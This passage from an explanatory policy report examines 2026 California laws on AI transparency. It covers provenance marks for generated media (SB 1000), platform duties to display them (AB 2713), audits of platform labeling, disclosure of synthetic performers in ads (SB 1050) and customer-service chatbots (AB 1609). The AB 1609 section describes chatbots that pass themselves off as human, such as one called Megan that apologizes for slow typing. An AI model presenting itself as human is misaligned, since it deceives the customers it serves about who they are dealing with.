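The procedure is milder than the one it replaces. The 2024 law gave a developer 96 hours to revoke the license, with no alternative. Becker's first draft cut that to 48 hours and the June draft raised it to 72, but termination was still the only option. The August 21 amendments added the option of a warning, which committee staff described as a "notice-and-cure" provision. Most developers will presumably prefer to give a warning, since it lets them keep a paying customer.

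Under the 2024 law, a licensee had to stop using the system once the developer had revoked its license. As amended, SB 1000 requires the licensee to stop only after it receives a notice. If PixelBarn terminates the license without sending one, this part of the Act no longer requires the card company to do anything, and PixelBarn would have to rely on contract or copyright law. Even so, a company that modifies a generator and offers it to the public may well have "produced" a system, and would then have to provide the marks itself as a covered provider.

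The procedure also doesn't begin until a developer knows that an "identifiable" licensee has made such a change, and the Act explicitly exempts developers from having to monitor or investigate their licensees. PixelBarn could legally have avoided ever looking at the card company's pictures. Unless journalists, competitors or customers complain, a licensee can leave the marking off indefinitely.

### The dispute over the visible label

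SB 1000 deletes the 2024 requirement that developers offer users the option of a visible label, called a manifest disclosure. The bill drew no registered opposition, but the deletion was its most disputed change.

Becker argued that visible labels send a "binary signal" that leads people to assume unlabeled content is authentic and labeled content is suspect, whether or not that is justified. Staff added that such labels are easy to spoof. According to the bill's findings, conflicts between visible and hidden information also damage trust. Such a conflict would arise if someone typed "AI-generated" across a genuine news photograph whose camera record shows that it is real.

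In a letter of support, the company ForensicVB relayed a report that offenders on the dark web label real child-abuse images as AI-generated, hoping that investigators will turn to other files first. The letter gives no source for the report, at least as the analyses quote it. Even if the report is true, it is more a reason not to trust visible labels than a reason not to offer them, because an offender can type a false label onto an image whatever the law requires of software companies.

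TechNet, a trade association of technology companies, welcomed the end of what it called "unfeasible manifest labeling requirements". "Unfeasible" is a strong word for a label that users could choose not to add. TechNet may have meant the 2024 law's requirement that the label, if chosen, be permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove, to the extent technically feasible. That is hard to achieve with a caption, because anyone can crop it out.

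CITED wanted to keep the label. It told the Senate committee that visible disclosures are "the most accessible way" for consumers to quickly tell where content came from. It accepted that a label can mislead but thought its usefulness outweighed that risk "in the vast majority of use cases". It also pointed out that Washington State's legislature had just passed HB 1170, which copies the California Act, including the visible label.

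Becker's objection also applies to hidden marks, Becker's own remedy, once someone displays what they contain. From January 2027, large platforms must tell users about the provenance data they find, and a post with no notice may look authentic, just as an unlabeled picture does. Hidden records do have the advantage of holding more than a yes or a no, since they can name the system and distinguish creation from alteration. But they will have much the same weakness as visible labels until 2028, when camera makers' duties begin and genuine photographs start to carry records of their own.

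The dispute depends partly on how viewers react to labels, and neither side, as quoted in the analyses, offered a study of that. The stakes were modest, because the label was optional and nobody who wanted to deceive would have chosen it. It would have helped honest users, who could have marked a picture in a standard way that survived in print, on television and on websites too small for the platform rules. Keeping the option would have placed little burden on developers, and the case against it seems too weak to justify the deletion. But SB 1000 doesn't prohibit visible labels, so developers can go on offering them. Other laws still require them in particular settings; AB 2355, a 2024 statute, does so for campaign material altered with AI.

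The European Union has kept visible labels and made deployers responsible for most of them. Article 50 of its AI Act began to apply on August 2, 2026, the same day as the older California rules. It requires developers to add machine-readable marks to AI-generated content, with an exception for standard editing, and requires deployers to disclose deepfakes and some AI-written text on matters of public interest, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* (2026). The Commission's questions and answers say the rules don't cover people who post deepfakes in a purely personal capacity. The marking duty is wider than California's because it covers text, and generators already on the market had until December 2, 2026 to comply, according to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026).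 Orrick's *EU AI Act* (2026) describes two other differences. The EU considers implementation costs and the state of the art when deciding what is technically feasible. Its guidelines also let developers choose their technique, though a voluntary code of practice that companies can follow to demonstrate compliance calls for at least two layers, signed metadata and an invisible watermark. A developer that follows the code has probably done most of the marking that California requires, but would still have to check the fields and provide a verification tool.

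### Small developers and open-weight models

In a statement included in the California Legislature's May floor analysis, Becker defended removing the user threshold by citing "the low implementation cost of current provenance standards relative to costs of model development". That comparison works for a company that trained its own model, but less well for PixelBarn if, like many small firms, it adapted a free model in a few weeks and so spent very little on development. The analysis doesn't estimate the cost of compliance in dollars. Writing a signed record into each file is probably cheap, since free software for it exists. A robust watermark, a tool that other programs can call and a procedure for licensees are more work for a two-person company.

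There is still good reason to cover small systems, because a deepfake from an obscure generator can do as much damage as one from a famous company, and a threshold gives people who want unmarked pictures an obvious place to go. The June analysis describes "nudification" websites and apps, which turn photographs of clothed people into fake nudes, and notes that open-source models have made the technology cheaper and easier to get. Such sites had more than 200 million visits in the first six months of 2024. Marking is a weak remedy for them, though, because their operators are among the least likely to comply, and a hidden mark does little for a student whose classmates are already sharing the picture.

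The Act is hardest to apply to open-weight models. A developer that publishes a model's weights can include code that marks every picture, but that code is often separate from the weights, so anyone who runs the model at home can delete it. The Act has little power over that person, because a private copy is not publicly accessible, so its owner is not a covered provider, and an anonymous downloader is not an identifiable licensee. If the same person puts the modified model on a public website, however, the marking and tool duties apply in full.

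The original developer's burden is lighter than the term "third-party licensee" suggests. It can notify downloaders of their obligations in the model's license, and it has no duty to look for people who remove the marking. If it learns that a named company has done so, it must end that company's legal right to use the model within 72 hours, but it cannot retrieve the copy. From January 2027, hosting sites may not knowingly offer a system that lacks the required marks, so an open-weight developer that ignores the Act risks losing its main means of distribution.

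SB 1000 gave small developers no time to prepare. It took effect the day Newsom signed it, whereas the EU gave existing systems four months. In principle, PixelBarn was liable for every unmarked picture it produced from September 30. The urgency clause made sense as a way to amend the rules for large developers before August 2, but by September its main effect was to apply the Act immediately to companies the Act had never covered. The analyses quote no letters from small developers, many of which may not have known about the bill, so the lack of opposition is poor evidence that they can easily comply.

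### What industry and disability groups asked for

TechNet, CITED and Disability Rights California, a legal advocacy organization, told the Assembly committee in June that they would support the bill if lawmakers amended it. CalMatters' tracker lists TechNet and CITED as supporters. The Senate's last floor analysis, from August 25, names neither, so CalMatters probably counted their conditional support as full support.

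TechNet wanted an exemption for systems supplied to businesses, arguing that a developer neither knows nor controls what its customers' users generate. The final text has no such exemption. TechNet's argument is weaker for marking than it would be for a rule about harmful content, because a generator can mark a picture without anyone knowing what it shows. TechNet also asked for more freedom to use operational data to maintain and improve the verification tool, but the August amendments did not change the limits on that use. It had more success with its complaint that the bill made model developers police their customers, since the notice-and-cure procedure moves much of that job to licensees and the Attorney General.

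Disability Rights California raised the most difficult objection. People with ALS, cerebral palsy and similar conditions may speak through AI voice tools, and the group warned that a mark would present their own words as synthetic speech and might reveal that they have a disability. It suggested exempting audio-based assistive technology. The bill as introduced in February had exempted accessibility products designed to keep their output from being downloaded or stored, but Becker removed that exemption in March. In June, worried that bad actors would exploit an exemption, he instead amended the bill to require every mark to state whether the system was primarily assistive technology.

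That field answers the first half of the objection but makes the second half worse. A listener who checks a recording would learn that the voice is not a deepfake, but also that the speaker probably has a disability. The August amendments postponed the field to January 1, 2029, exempted assistive systems until then and prohibited false claims to the exemption, but they did not resolve the privacy problem. Unless the Legislature changes the law, marks in recordings from assistive systems will begin to suggest on that date that the speaker has a disability.

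The postponement also has a drafting flaw. The special fine for falsely presenting a system as assistive technology expires on January 1, 2029, and the Act's ordinary fine expressly does not apply to that offense. From then on, a false claim in an advertisement would be unlawful but carry no penalty under the Act, although a false entry in the mark itself would presumably still break the marking rules.

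### The 59 days under the older rules

SB 1000 had enough votes to pass but missed its own deadline by a wide margin. Becker introduced it on February 9, and the Senate passed it in May. Two Assembly committees then approved it with no votes against, and by July 2 it was ready for the full Assembly, a month before the Act was due to take effect. The Assembly did not act on it again until August 21, when it voted 55 to 17 to suspend one of its rules and amended the bill on the floor. It passed the bill 72 to 0 four days later. The Senate agreed to the changes on August 27, and the bill reached Newsom on September 2.

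From August 2 to September 29, large developers had to follow rules that the Legislature was about to replace. In August, Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026) explained the older rules to the law firm's clients and warned that SB 1000 "could vastly expand the scope and application" of the Act. A developer that had built everything on time then had to add a field to its hidden marks and apply new privacy rules to its tool. Any visible label it had built was no longer necessary.

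The Legislature gave some protection to developers that had waited. A lawsuit filed under the Act before September 30 cannot continue if the conduct is lawful under the new text. For example, the state could not keep suing a company for failing to offer a visible label in August, but it could keep suing one that had put no hidden marks in its pictures. The clause does not mention suits filed after September 30 over the same 59 days. A prosecutor would have little reason to sue over a duty that no longer exists, so the omission matters mostly to developers that want certainty about their past conduct.

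## What large online platforms must show their users (AB 2713)

The hidden marks that SB 1000 requires help viewers only if large online platforms read the marks and show what they find. AB 2713 sets out what those platforms must do from January 1, 2027. Assemblymember Buffy Wicks wrote both AB 2713 and AB 853, and the new bill rewrites the earlier law's platform duties before they take effect.

### The duties that begin in January 2027

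Under the final text, which CalMatters reproduces, a large online platform must check for provenance data "embedded into, attached to, or otherwise associated with" the content it distributes. The platform must then give users an interface that reliably shows whether that data, or a digital signature, identifies the content as made or substantially altered by generative AI, or as captured by a device such as a phone.

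The interface must let users see whether the content has provenance data, whether it has a digital signature and, where applicable, which AI system or device produced it. This information must be "clearly and conspicuously available".

Platforms must also let users inspect the system provenance data itself. They can display it on their own screen, link to a website or app that displays it, or let users download it.

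Finally, a platform may not knowingly strip system provenance data or a digital signature from content that people upload, view or download there. The ban applies "to the extent technically feasible".

AB 2713 doesn't specify a label's wording, size or position. The phrase "clearly and conspicuously" probably rules out a notice that viewers find only by opening a video's description. But the information only has to be conspicuously available, not displayed, so a platform could argue that a recognizable icon leading to a panel of details is enough.

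The bill doesn't require platforms to act on data unless it complies or works with a widely adopted specification from an established standards body, so they can ignore a mark that a developer invented for its own use. They also don't have to keep, display or offer for download any personal information, such as a photographer's name. Platforms would probably be safest keeping the whole record in the file and not displaying the name, because deleting a name from a signed record would invalidate the signature, which the ban on stripping protects.

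### What AB 2713 changed, and why

The older wording in the table comes from Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.3.1*.

| Subject | AB 853 (2025) | AB 2713 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Where the data is | Embedded in or attached to the content | Also "otherwise associated with" the content |
| What the interface reports | That data is available which reliably indicates an AI or camera origin | Whether any data or signature identifies the content as coming from AI or a camera |
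| What users can download | The content with its data | The data alone, in a format that is hard to attach to unrelated content |
| Where the stripping ban applies | Uploads and content on the platform | Downloads as well |
| Which data counts | Data that complies with a widely adopted specification | Data that complies or is interoperable with one |
| Personal information | No separate provision | No duty to keep it, show it or offer it for download |

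Wicks introduced the bill in February as a placeholder that changed a few words in a rule about court pleadings. In March it became a proposal to raise the Act's fine by $500, and in April it took up its present subject. No lawmaker voted against it at any stage.

The April rewrite responded to worries about piracy. AB 853 had allowed platforms to meet the inspection duty by letting users download a video with its data. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2713* (2026), copyright owners told Wicks privately that this would make it easier to copy films and music from social media. Wicks first proposed making downloads "subject to any applicable federal copyright laws", which would have changed little, since those laws applied anyway. The committee went further and replaced the option to download the content with an option to download only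 the data. The Motion Picture Association and the Recording Industry Association of America later supported the bill. The copyright owners' worry was somewhat overstated, because no platform had to choose the download option, but the change took almost nothing away from viewers.

The downloaded data must be in a format that makes it hard to attach to unrelated content. Otherwise someone could attach the record of a genuine photograph to a fake.

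The committee also extended the stripping ban to downloads. In a published statement, Wicks referred only in general terms to protecting creators and giving users meaningful information. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group, made the fuller argument that labels "collapse into formalities" if the data disappears when content leaves the platform. People often save videos from one service and post them on another, so extending the ban to downloads is probably the most useful change in the bill.

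Another April change, the addition of the phrase "otherwise associated with", could matter more than lawmakers seem to have realized. Under AB 853, it was doubtful whether a platform had to look beyond the file itself. The new phrase plausibly covers a record that is no longer in the file but can be found in an outside database through a watermark or fingerprint. The Senate's analysis treats the change as one of several technical and clarifying amendments, and the bill doesn't specify how many databases a platform would have to search.

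On August 21, lawmakers narrowed the interface requirement. The bill had required an interface that reliably indicates whether content was generated by AI, which a court could have read as requiring platforms to recognize AI content that has no marks. Under the final text, a platform has to report only what the data or signature indicates. The same amendments added the limit on personal information and extended the bill to data that is interoperable with a standard. The Senate's analysis says that the amendments refined the interface provisions but gives no reason. Platforms gain the most from the narrower requirement, though none is listed among the bill's registered supporters or opponents.

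### One video, from upload to a viewer's screen

Suppose a PixelBarn customer generates a ten-second video of a flooded street and posts it on January 12, 2027, to ClipBay, an invented video service with 30 million monthly users. The file has a signed record that names PixelBarn and a watermark that contains the record's identifier.

ClipBay's software needs to read the record as soon as the video is uploaded. Video services usually convert an upload into several smaller copies for different screens and connections, and the conversion tends to drop the metadata. It also changes the pixels, so PixelBarn's signature would no longer match the copies even if the record survived. ClipBay can save the original record and attach to each copy a new signed record of ClipBay's conversion, with a reference to PixelBarn's record.

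A viewer in Oakland then sees the video in her feed with the label "Made with AI". Tapping the label opens a panel showing that PixelBarn's system made the video and that the file has provenance data and a digital signature. Because ClipBay shows the rest of the system provenance data in the same panel, it doesn't need to offer a link or a download.

She saves the video to her phone and posts it on a second large platform. ClipBay must leave the system provenance data and signature in the saved copy as far as it can, so the second platform can read them and show its own label.

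Her brother records his screen instead and posts the recording. The new file has no record from PixelBarn, although the watermark may have survived. If the watermark works with a widely adopted specification, the second platform probably has to look for it. If it is PixelBarn's own invention, the platform can ignore it, and the flood will appear without a label.

### Content Credentials and a warning from Microsoft

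Platforms will mostly read Content Credentials, the public name for records that follow the C2PA standard. Each record, called a manifest, is a signed set of statements about a file's origin, its edits and any use of AI, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). Adobe's software and several image generators attach them. In October 2023, Leica released the first consumer camera that did so, and Nikon, Canon and Google have since released cameras or phones with the feature.

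A valid credential establishes less than many people assume. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026), a critique of the C2PA standard, says that C2PA promises only that software can detect tampering with the credentials and changes to certain parts of the file. The check skips other parts, which fall in an "exclusion range". The critique adds that C2PA's promoters have sometimes overstated what the technology delivers. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) points out that even a perfect check would give no information about events that nobody recorded.

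*Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft study (Young, Vaughan et al., 2026), warns that California's platform rules could spread false information. Many files contain older types of metadata, such as EXIF and IPTC, with unsigned fields that anyone can edit. This metadata also follows widely adopted specifications, so a platform that must show any standard-compliant data may show forgeries. The study recommends that platforms by default show the public only results they can verify with high confidence, and clearly set apart anything weaker.

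The January 2026 study concerns AB 853's wording, and AB 2713 probably makes the problem slightly worse. AB 853 asked platforms to disclose data "that reliably indicates" where content came from, which gave them a reason to leave out metadata they didn't trust. In AB 2713, "reliably" describes the interface, so a platform must accurately report what the data indicates, even if the data is doubtful. But it must also report whether there is a digital signature, so it could use one label for signed records and a more cautious one for the rest. Microsoft has an interest here because it helped found C2PA and owns LinkedIn, but its point about unsigned metadata is sound.

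A platform that trusted only signed records, however, would miss images from Meta's AI tools, which mark them with an unsigned IPTC field. IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress* (2026), from the press-standards body that maintains the field, recommends that AI tools write both signed and unsigned metadata.

### How often platforms label marked content

Journalists and researchers have tested platforms by generating AI content, posting it and counting how many posts the platforms labeled. All four tests below took place before platforms had any duty under California law.

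| Test | Date | Sample | Labeled |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Washington Post | October 2025 | 1 video on 8 platforms | 1 of 8 |
| Indicator, first audit | October 2025 | 516 posts on 5 platforms | 169 (33%) |
| Indicator, second audit | March 2026 | More than 200 images and videos on 5 platforms | From 14% on Instagram to 67% on LinkedIn and Pinterest |
| Rijsbosch and colleagues | September 2026 | 59 uploads to 4 platforms | 36 (61%) |

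Washington Post reporters made a clip with OpenAI's video app Sora, confirmed that it had Content Credentials and posted it to eight platforms with default settings (*We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps*, 2025). Only YouTube disclosed anything, and viewers had to open the video's description to see the notice, which read "Altered or synthetic content" and did not mention AI. All eight platforms removed the credentials, which suggests that removal was normal practice, though one clip is too few to estimate a labeling rate.

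Indicator, an online publication about digital deception, posted its 516 items over three weeks on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. Pinterest did best, labeling 55 percent. Google and Meta regularly failed to label content from their own AI tools, and TikTok labeled only videos made with its in-app tool. Andy Parsons of Adobe, a leading figure in C2PA, acknowledged that many platforms read the data but sometimes use it internally without showing it to users.

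Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* describes the second audit, which used Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. Every platform except Instagram had improved. Whether a label appeared depended on the tool, the platform and the device used for the upload. IPTC traced many failures to incompatible formats. Instagram apparently checked for the IPTC field but not for C2PA records, while LinkedIn did the reverse. Pinterest checked for both but could not read Google's more complex version of C2PA.

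Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues ran the most recent and most varied test, reported in *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026). On September 21 they used ten AI tools to generate 17 images and videos of a person walking down a street, and uploaded them to Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube. Fifteen of the 17 files had machine-readable marks. After 24 hours, Instagram had labeled 14 of 17 uploads, TikTok 10 of 17, X 7 of 17 and YouTube 5 of 8.

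Platforms seem to be getting better, with Instagram rising from 14 percent to 82 percent, but the tests used different tools and small samples, and progress was uneven. In March, YouTube labeled everything that Indicator made with OpenAI's models, yet in September it did not label the one OpenAI video that Rijsbosch and colleagues uploaded. TikTok, which says it reads C2PA data, did not label an OpenAI image and an OpenAI video that contained it.

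These were also easy cases, because the testers uploaded fresh files and didn't try to hide their origin. Rijsbosch and colleagues also studied posts already in circulation. They collected 10,722 posts by searching for words such as "war", "police" and "storm", plus a few terms about AI, and examined 500 by hand. Among the 400 posts from searches on risky subjects, they identified 43 deepfakes, of which only 14 (33 percent) had a platform label. Deepfakes across the whole sample had a median of 160,000 views. The researchers counted a post as AI-generated only if they saw clear signs, so they may have missed the most convincing fakes.

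An earlier study by AI Forensics, a European research group, found that about half of the AI imagery in TikTok search results was labeled, compared with 23 percent on Instagram. The Instagram figure is based on only 13 posts.

### What survives compression, screenshots and downloads

Screenshots, re-encoding and most upload processes strip Content Credentials metadata, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*. Rijsbosch and colleagues downloaded their test posts wherever the platform allowed it and found that most of the original marks were gone.

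The exceptions were marks that Google's and OpenAI's own verification tools could still read, including Google's invisible watermark, SynthID. These marks held up better than the Assembly committee's low opinion of watermarks would suggest. But only four of the 17 files had a SynthID watermark, and the researchers tested normal platform processing rather than screenshots or heavy editing. The result shows little more than that a good watermark can survive an upload and a download.

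Young and colleagues reach a similar view in their comparison of methods. They rate invisible watermarks as resistant to removal by platforms and signed metadata as not resistant. They rate no method or combination of methods as resistant to deliberate removal. Watermarks are also easier to forge than signed metadata. The researchers therefore recommend using the two together, so that if the metadata is lost, the watermark can be used to find a stored copy. Fingerprints can also be used this way, but they sometimes match the wrong file, so the researchers suggest having a person review the matches, which would be expensive for a platform with billions of posts.

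### Which failures the new duties reach

Starting in January, AB 2713 will bar Instagram from reading IPTC fields while ignoring C2PA records, and LinkedIn from doing the reverse, because both formats very likely count as widely adopted specifications. A platform also can't read the data for its own purposes and keep it from users. Platforms will probably have to move notices that appear only in descriptions. In Rijsbosch and colleagues' full collection, 40 percent of Instagram's AI labels and 18 percent of YouTube's appeared only in the description, while all of TikTok's and X's were directly visible.

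The stripping ban should lead more platforms to keep provenance data in downloaded files. TikTok already writes its own AI labels into files users save, in both ordinary metadata and C2PA form, so it would be hard for a competitor to argue that keeping such data is technically infeasible. After a year of published tests, a platform would also have trouble claiming it didn't know that its software still strips credentials.

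It is less certain that AB 2713 covers the marks that best survive platform processing. Google's and OpenAI's watermarks survived it, but the researchers needed each company's own tool to read them. It is unclear whether such a watermark complies with or is interoperable with a widely adopted specification. The argument that platforms have a duty is stronger when the watermark leads to a stored C2PA record, since that record is arguably "associated with" the content. SB 1000 requires developers to let other software query their verification tools, which will give platforms a practical way to check, but AB 2713 doesn't expressly require them to use it.

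The duties don't cover content that never had a machine-readable mark. In the September test, files from the generator Luma had only a visible watermark, and platforms labeled two of seven uploads. SB 1000 should reduce the number of such files, but it can't do much about people who run modified open-weight models at home. AB 2713 applies to everything a platform distributes, including older posts, but if the platform deleted a post's machine-readable data years ago, it may have nothing left to detect.

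The European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to reduce systemic risks and lists prominent labels on deepfakes as one possible measure, as Rijsbosch and colleagues explain. This measure is broader than California's requirement because it covers deepfakes with or without marks, while California's applies only where there is data to find. However, the Act doesn't directly oblige platforms to use labels, so it is less binding than California's requirement.

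### What labels do to viewers' beliefs

Even a label that appears reliably may mislead people. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 1,354 people in the United States and the EU saw 24 simulated social media posts and said whether they believed each post's claim. Half the posts had AI-generated images and half had images made by people, and each set was split evenly between true and false claims. One group saw no labels, a second saw "AI-Generated" on every AI image, and a third saw labels that were wrong for a third of the posts.

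Labels helped a little with false claims illustrated with AI images, where lawmakers would most want them to help. Participants correctly rejected these claims 84.9 percent of the time with a label and 82.1 percent of the time without one. But people who saw labels were also less likely to believe true claims illustrated with AI images, and more likely to believe false claims illustrated with human-made ones. Overall, they were slightly worse at telling true claims from false. Many seem to have used the label to judge whether the claim was true, although it only described how the image was made.

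The effect on unlabeled posts fits earlier research. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) reviews experiments and reports that when only some items have a warning, people find the rest more credible, even after researchers explain the labeling policy. It also describes a study in which Maurice Jakesch and colleagues showed people identical human-written Airbnb profiles. Describing a profile as AI-written lowered trust in it only when participants thought they were seeing a mixture of AI and human profiles, and social media feeds also mix AI and human content.

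This supports Senator Becker's worry about unlabeled content, which also applies to the notices that platforms must show from January. The effect may be worse on real platforms, where Rijsbosch and colleagues found labels on only a third of deepfakes about risky subjects. In the experiment, even the group with faulty labels saw labels on two thirds of the AI images. However, the effects that Höltervennhoff and colleagues measured were small, and they are not a reason to prefer a feed without labels.

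*From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) argues that treating a missing mark as suspicious would be fair only if nearly all content had marks. AB 2713 requires platforms to show when a camera captured something, and such labels might eventually give viewers a reason to trust genuine pictures. Höltervennhoff and colleagues didn't test these labels, which will remain rare for some years.

A label's effect also depends on its wording. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) summarizes experiments in which Wittenberg and colleagues compared labels about how content was made with labels warning that it might mislead. Both kinds reduced belief in misleading posts, but labels that mentioned only AI had little effect on whether people intended to share or otherwise engage with a post. AB 2713 requires only information about origin, so it will probably do more to inform viewers than to stop misleading videos from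 spreading, though platforms can add their own warnings.

Creators whose human-made work is mistakenly labeled as AI have little recourse. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026), a study of 40 platforms' policies, found that only Pinterest and Vimeo offered an appeal against such labels. YouTube has since begun to let creators remove labels that its own detection system applied, but not labels based on more reliable signals. AB 2713 does not require platforms to offer an appeal.

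## Telling people when they are dealing with AI

AB 2713 requires labels that describe content, while three other 2026 bills deal with AI that takes the place of a person: an actor in an advertisement (SB 1050), a customer service agent (AB 1609) or a resident writing to a city council (SB 1159). All three take effect on January 1, 2027.

### Synthetic performers in advertisements (SB 1050)

SB 1050, whose final text GovBuddy reproduces, makes it unlawful to "create and cause to be published" an advertisement that prominently includes a synthetic performer without a clear and conspicuous disclosure. A synthetic performer is a digital figure, voice or other representation made at least partly with generative AI. It must give a realistic impression of a human performance and not be recognizable as any identifiable person. The bill therefore doesn't require disclosure for a cartoon bear or an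 AI copy of a famous actor. The second exclusion is odd if the aim is to protect viewers, because a fake celebrity can fool them just as easily.

The performer counts as prominent if it does any of the following:

- demonstrates or illustrates the product in the foreground
- delivers the narration or sales message, on or off camera
- illustrates or reacts to that narration or message

Suppose a mattress chain in Bakersfield uses AI to generate a 30-second ad to run on a streaming service. In the ad, a realistic AI-generated woman lies down on a mattress and tells viewers that her back has stopped hurting. The ad needs a notice because she demonstrates the product and delivers the sales message. A second ad, in which a hired actor does the talking while AI-generated shoppers walk past the window, needs no notice. If the shoppers stopped and gaped when the actor announced the price, the ad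 would arguably need one, since they would be reacting to the message.

The law covers only advertisements meant to sell goods or services, so it leaves out election advertisements and most charity appeals. It is unclear whether it covers still photographs. The definition of an advertisement begins with "any audio, video, or audiovisual message" but also includes any "digital communication, or other representation". A clothing store that shows its jackets on AI-generated models could argue that the opening words limit the rest, which would exclude its photographs. It is surprising that lawmakers did not settle this, since so many online shops use still pictures.

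The notice must closely follow the wording of either "this performance features a synthetic performer" or "no human performer is depicted". Neither sentence mentions AI, and many viewers won't know what a synthetic performer is. The second would be untrue in an advertisement that combines human actors with a synthetic narrator. A platform might show a label such as "Made with AI" under AB 2713, but that may not be close enough to either sentence, so relying on it would be risky for an advertiser. The notice must also be difficult to miss in the medium used, so in a radio advertisement someone would presumably have to read it aloud.

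### Who is responsible, and who is exempt

The duty falls on whoever creates the advertisement *and* causes its publication. If an agency makes the mattress video and the chain buys the airtime, the chain can argue that it didn't create the video, and the agency can argue that it didn't publish it. A court would probably treat a company that commissions an advertisement as one of its creators, but the text doesn't make this clear.

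Broadcasters, websites and streaming services do not have to check the advertisements they carry. They must act only after someone serves them with a court order finding that an advertisement breaks the law or barring its creator from publishing it. They must then take it down in California and stop accepting payment for it as soon as is commercially reasonable and technically feasible. According to a California Legislature committee analysis, an earlier version of the bill was broader and applied to anyone who used a synthetic performer in connection with an advertisement's "creation or dissemination". The Senate Judiciary Committee later reported that Senator Ashby had agreed to amendments on the bill's scope and on publishers' liability.

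Advertisements for films, television, video games and other expressive works are exempt if they use the synthetic performer in the same way as the work does. A trailer can show a film's synthetic character without a notice, but adding a synthetic narrator to the trailer for an all-human film would probably require one. The law also exempts advertisements that use generative AI only to translate a human performer's words or to provide accessibility features, so a company could use AI to dub its actor into Spanish without a notice.

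New York already had a law on synthetic performers, and advertisers that run national campaigns will have to follow both states' laws. According to the law firm Greenspoon Marder, New York generally requires a disclosure whenever an advertiser with actual knowledge uses a synthetic performer. California's law doesn't expressly require actual knowledge, but it applies only if the performer is prominent. The AI-generated shoppers in the chain's second video could therefore need a notice in New York even though California doesn't require one. New York's law excludes audio-only advertisements, so only California requires a notice for a synthetic voice that sells mattresses on the radio. For most national advertisers, the simplest course is to put a notice on any advertisement that either state covers.

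### Is a synthetic actor different from a human one?

SAG-AFTRA, the actors' union, sponsored SB 1050. Other unions and the advocacy groups TechEquity Action and CITED supported it. The Motion Picture Association and industry groups opposed an early version, but opposition had largely faded by the end of the session, when the Senate approved the final text 40 to 0.

Reason Foundation's *California’s Senate Bill 1050 takes a narrower approach* makes the best argument against the bill. The libertarian think tank points out that California does not make advertisers disclose that they use actors. Advertisers use phrases such as "actor portrayal" when viewers might otherwise think they are hearing from a real customer. Reason therefore proposed requiring a notice only when a synthetic performer poses as a real customer or client. Under that rule, the woman with the bad back would still need a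 notice, but a synthetic presenter who only read prices would not.

This is largely right as consumer protection. Viewers already know that a presenter is paid to be enthusiastic, and it is hard to see what they lose if the presenter is software. Demonstrations are different, because an actor who wipes a stain off a carpet on camera has at least removed a stain, whereas a generated video shows only what the advertiser asked for. SB 1050 also handles demonstrations badly, since it requires no notice if the generated video shows the stain disappearing with nobody in the picture. The notice depends on whether the ad shows a generated person rather than on what it claims about the product, so the law makes more sense as protection for actors than for shoppers.

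The notice may still make shoppers trust an advertisement less. That happened with Airbnb profiles described as AI-written when they were mixed with human-written ones, and commercial breaks will also mix human and synthetic actors. But the effect may not carry over, because people may expect less honesty from an advertisement than from a host's profile. If it does, it will encourage advertisers to hire human actors, but also to generate advertisements without people in them.

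CalMatters' *SB 1146* (2026) describes a narrower bill aimed at a more dangerous kind of advertisement. It would have required a clear disclosure when an ad for a health product showed an AI-generated or AI-altered health care provider. Unlike SB 1050, it covered digital replicas of real people. SB 1050 applies to an ad in which an invented doctor recommends a supplement, but not to one that uses a fake video of a real doctor. A committee held SB 1146 on August 13.

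### Customer service chatbots (AB 1609)

AB 1609 prohibits businesses with more than $500 million in gross annual revenue nationwide from ever representing that a customer service chatbot is human. They must also disclose that the chatbot is not human if a reasonable person would probably be misled. A chatbot called Megan that apologizes for typing slowly would therefore need a notice, but one called HelpBot with a picture of a robot might not.

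AB 1609 adds to California's 2018 law on bots without replacing it. CalMatters' copy of the bill summarizes the older law as a ban on using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to sell them something, "among other things". The ban also covers misleading people in this way to influence a vote in an election. The older law does not require every bot to identify itself, but disclosing a bot protects the person who uses it.

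| | 2018 bot law | AB 1609 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Anyone who uses a bot | Businesses with over $500 million in annual revenue |
| What it covers | Automated online accounts | Customer service chatbots, including ones that speak |
| When it applies | When someone means to deceive people to make a sale or sway a vote | When a reasonable customer would probably be misled |
| Access to a human | No requirement | On request, during business hours |

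The difference matters most after a sale. Suppose a customer in California uses a national furniture chain's online chat because her new table arrived with a leg missing, and a chatbot called Megan answers. Under the 2018 law, the chain could argue that the chatbot was not trying to sell anything and that nobody meant to deceive the customer. From January, neither argument will help. The notice must be in the medium the chatbot uses, so it must appear in the chat window, or be spoken if the customer phones and reaches a synthetic voice.

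She types "agent". The chain's system must recognize ordinary requests like this, and the chain must then make a good-faith effort either to connect her to a person by 4:15 or to give her a specific appointment within one business day, which here means by Wednesday afternoon. Once she reaches an agent, the chain must try not to keep her waiting for more than 15 minutes at a time or more than an hour in total. An online business that has a telephone service must also post the number clearly on its website, which may help customers as much as anything else in the bill.

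A business does not have to open a phone line if it had none on January 1, 2027, and the 15-minute limit does not apply to emails, web forms or voicemail. Pharmacies subject to the state's rule on patient consultations can instead return a call within one business hour. The law also excuses delays caused by emergencies, outages and other events beyond a company's reasonable control.

"Good faith" makes the time limits much less strict than they look. A business meets the requirement if it uses "commercially reasonable and practicable standards" that it designed to achieve compliance. If the furniture chain has a sensible staffing plan and the customer still waits 50 minutes, it probably hasn't broken the law. The good faith standard doesn't apply to the duty to disclose.

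### Customers whom AB 1609 may miss

The law's definition of "customer" doesn't fit shoppers who have no account. It defines a customer as a person who lives in California, and it determines where someone lives from the address on their account. Someone who asks about a sofa before opening an account has no such address. Lawmakers evidently meant to cover these shoppers, since the bill elsewhere mentions service to "prospective and existing customers".

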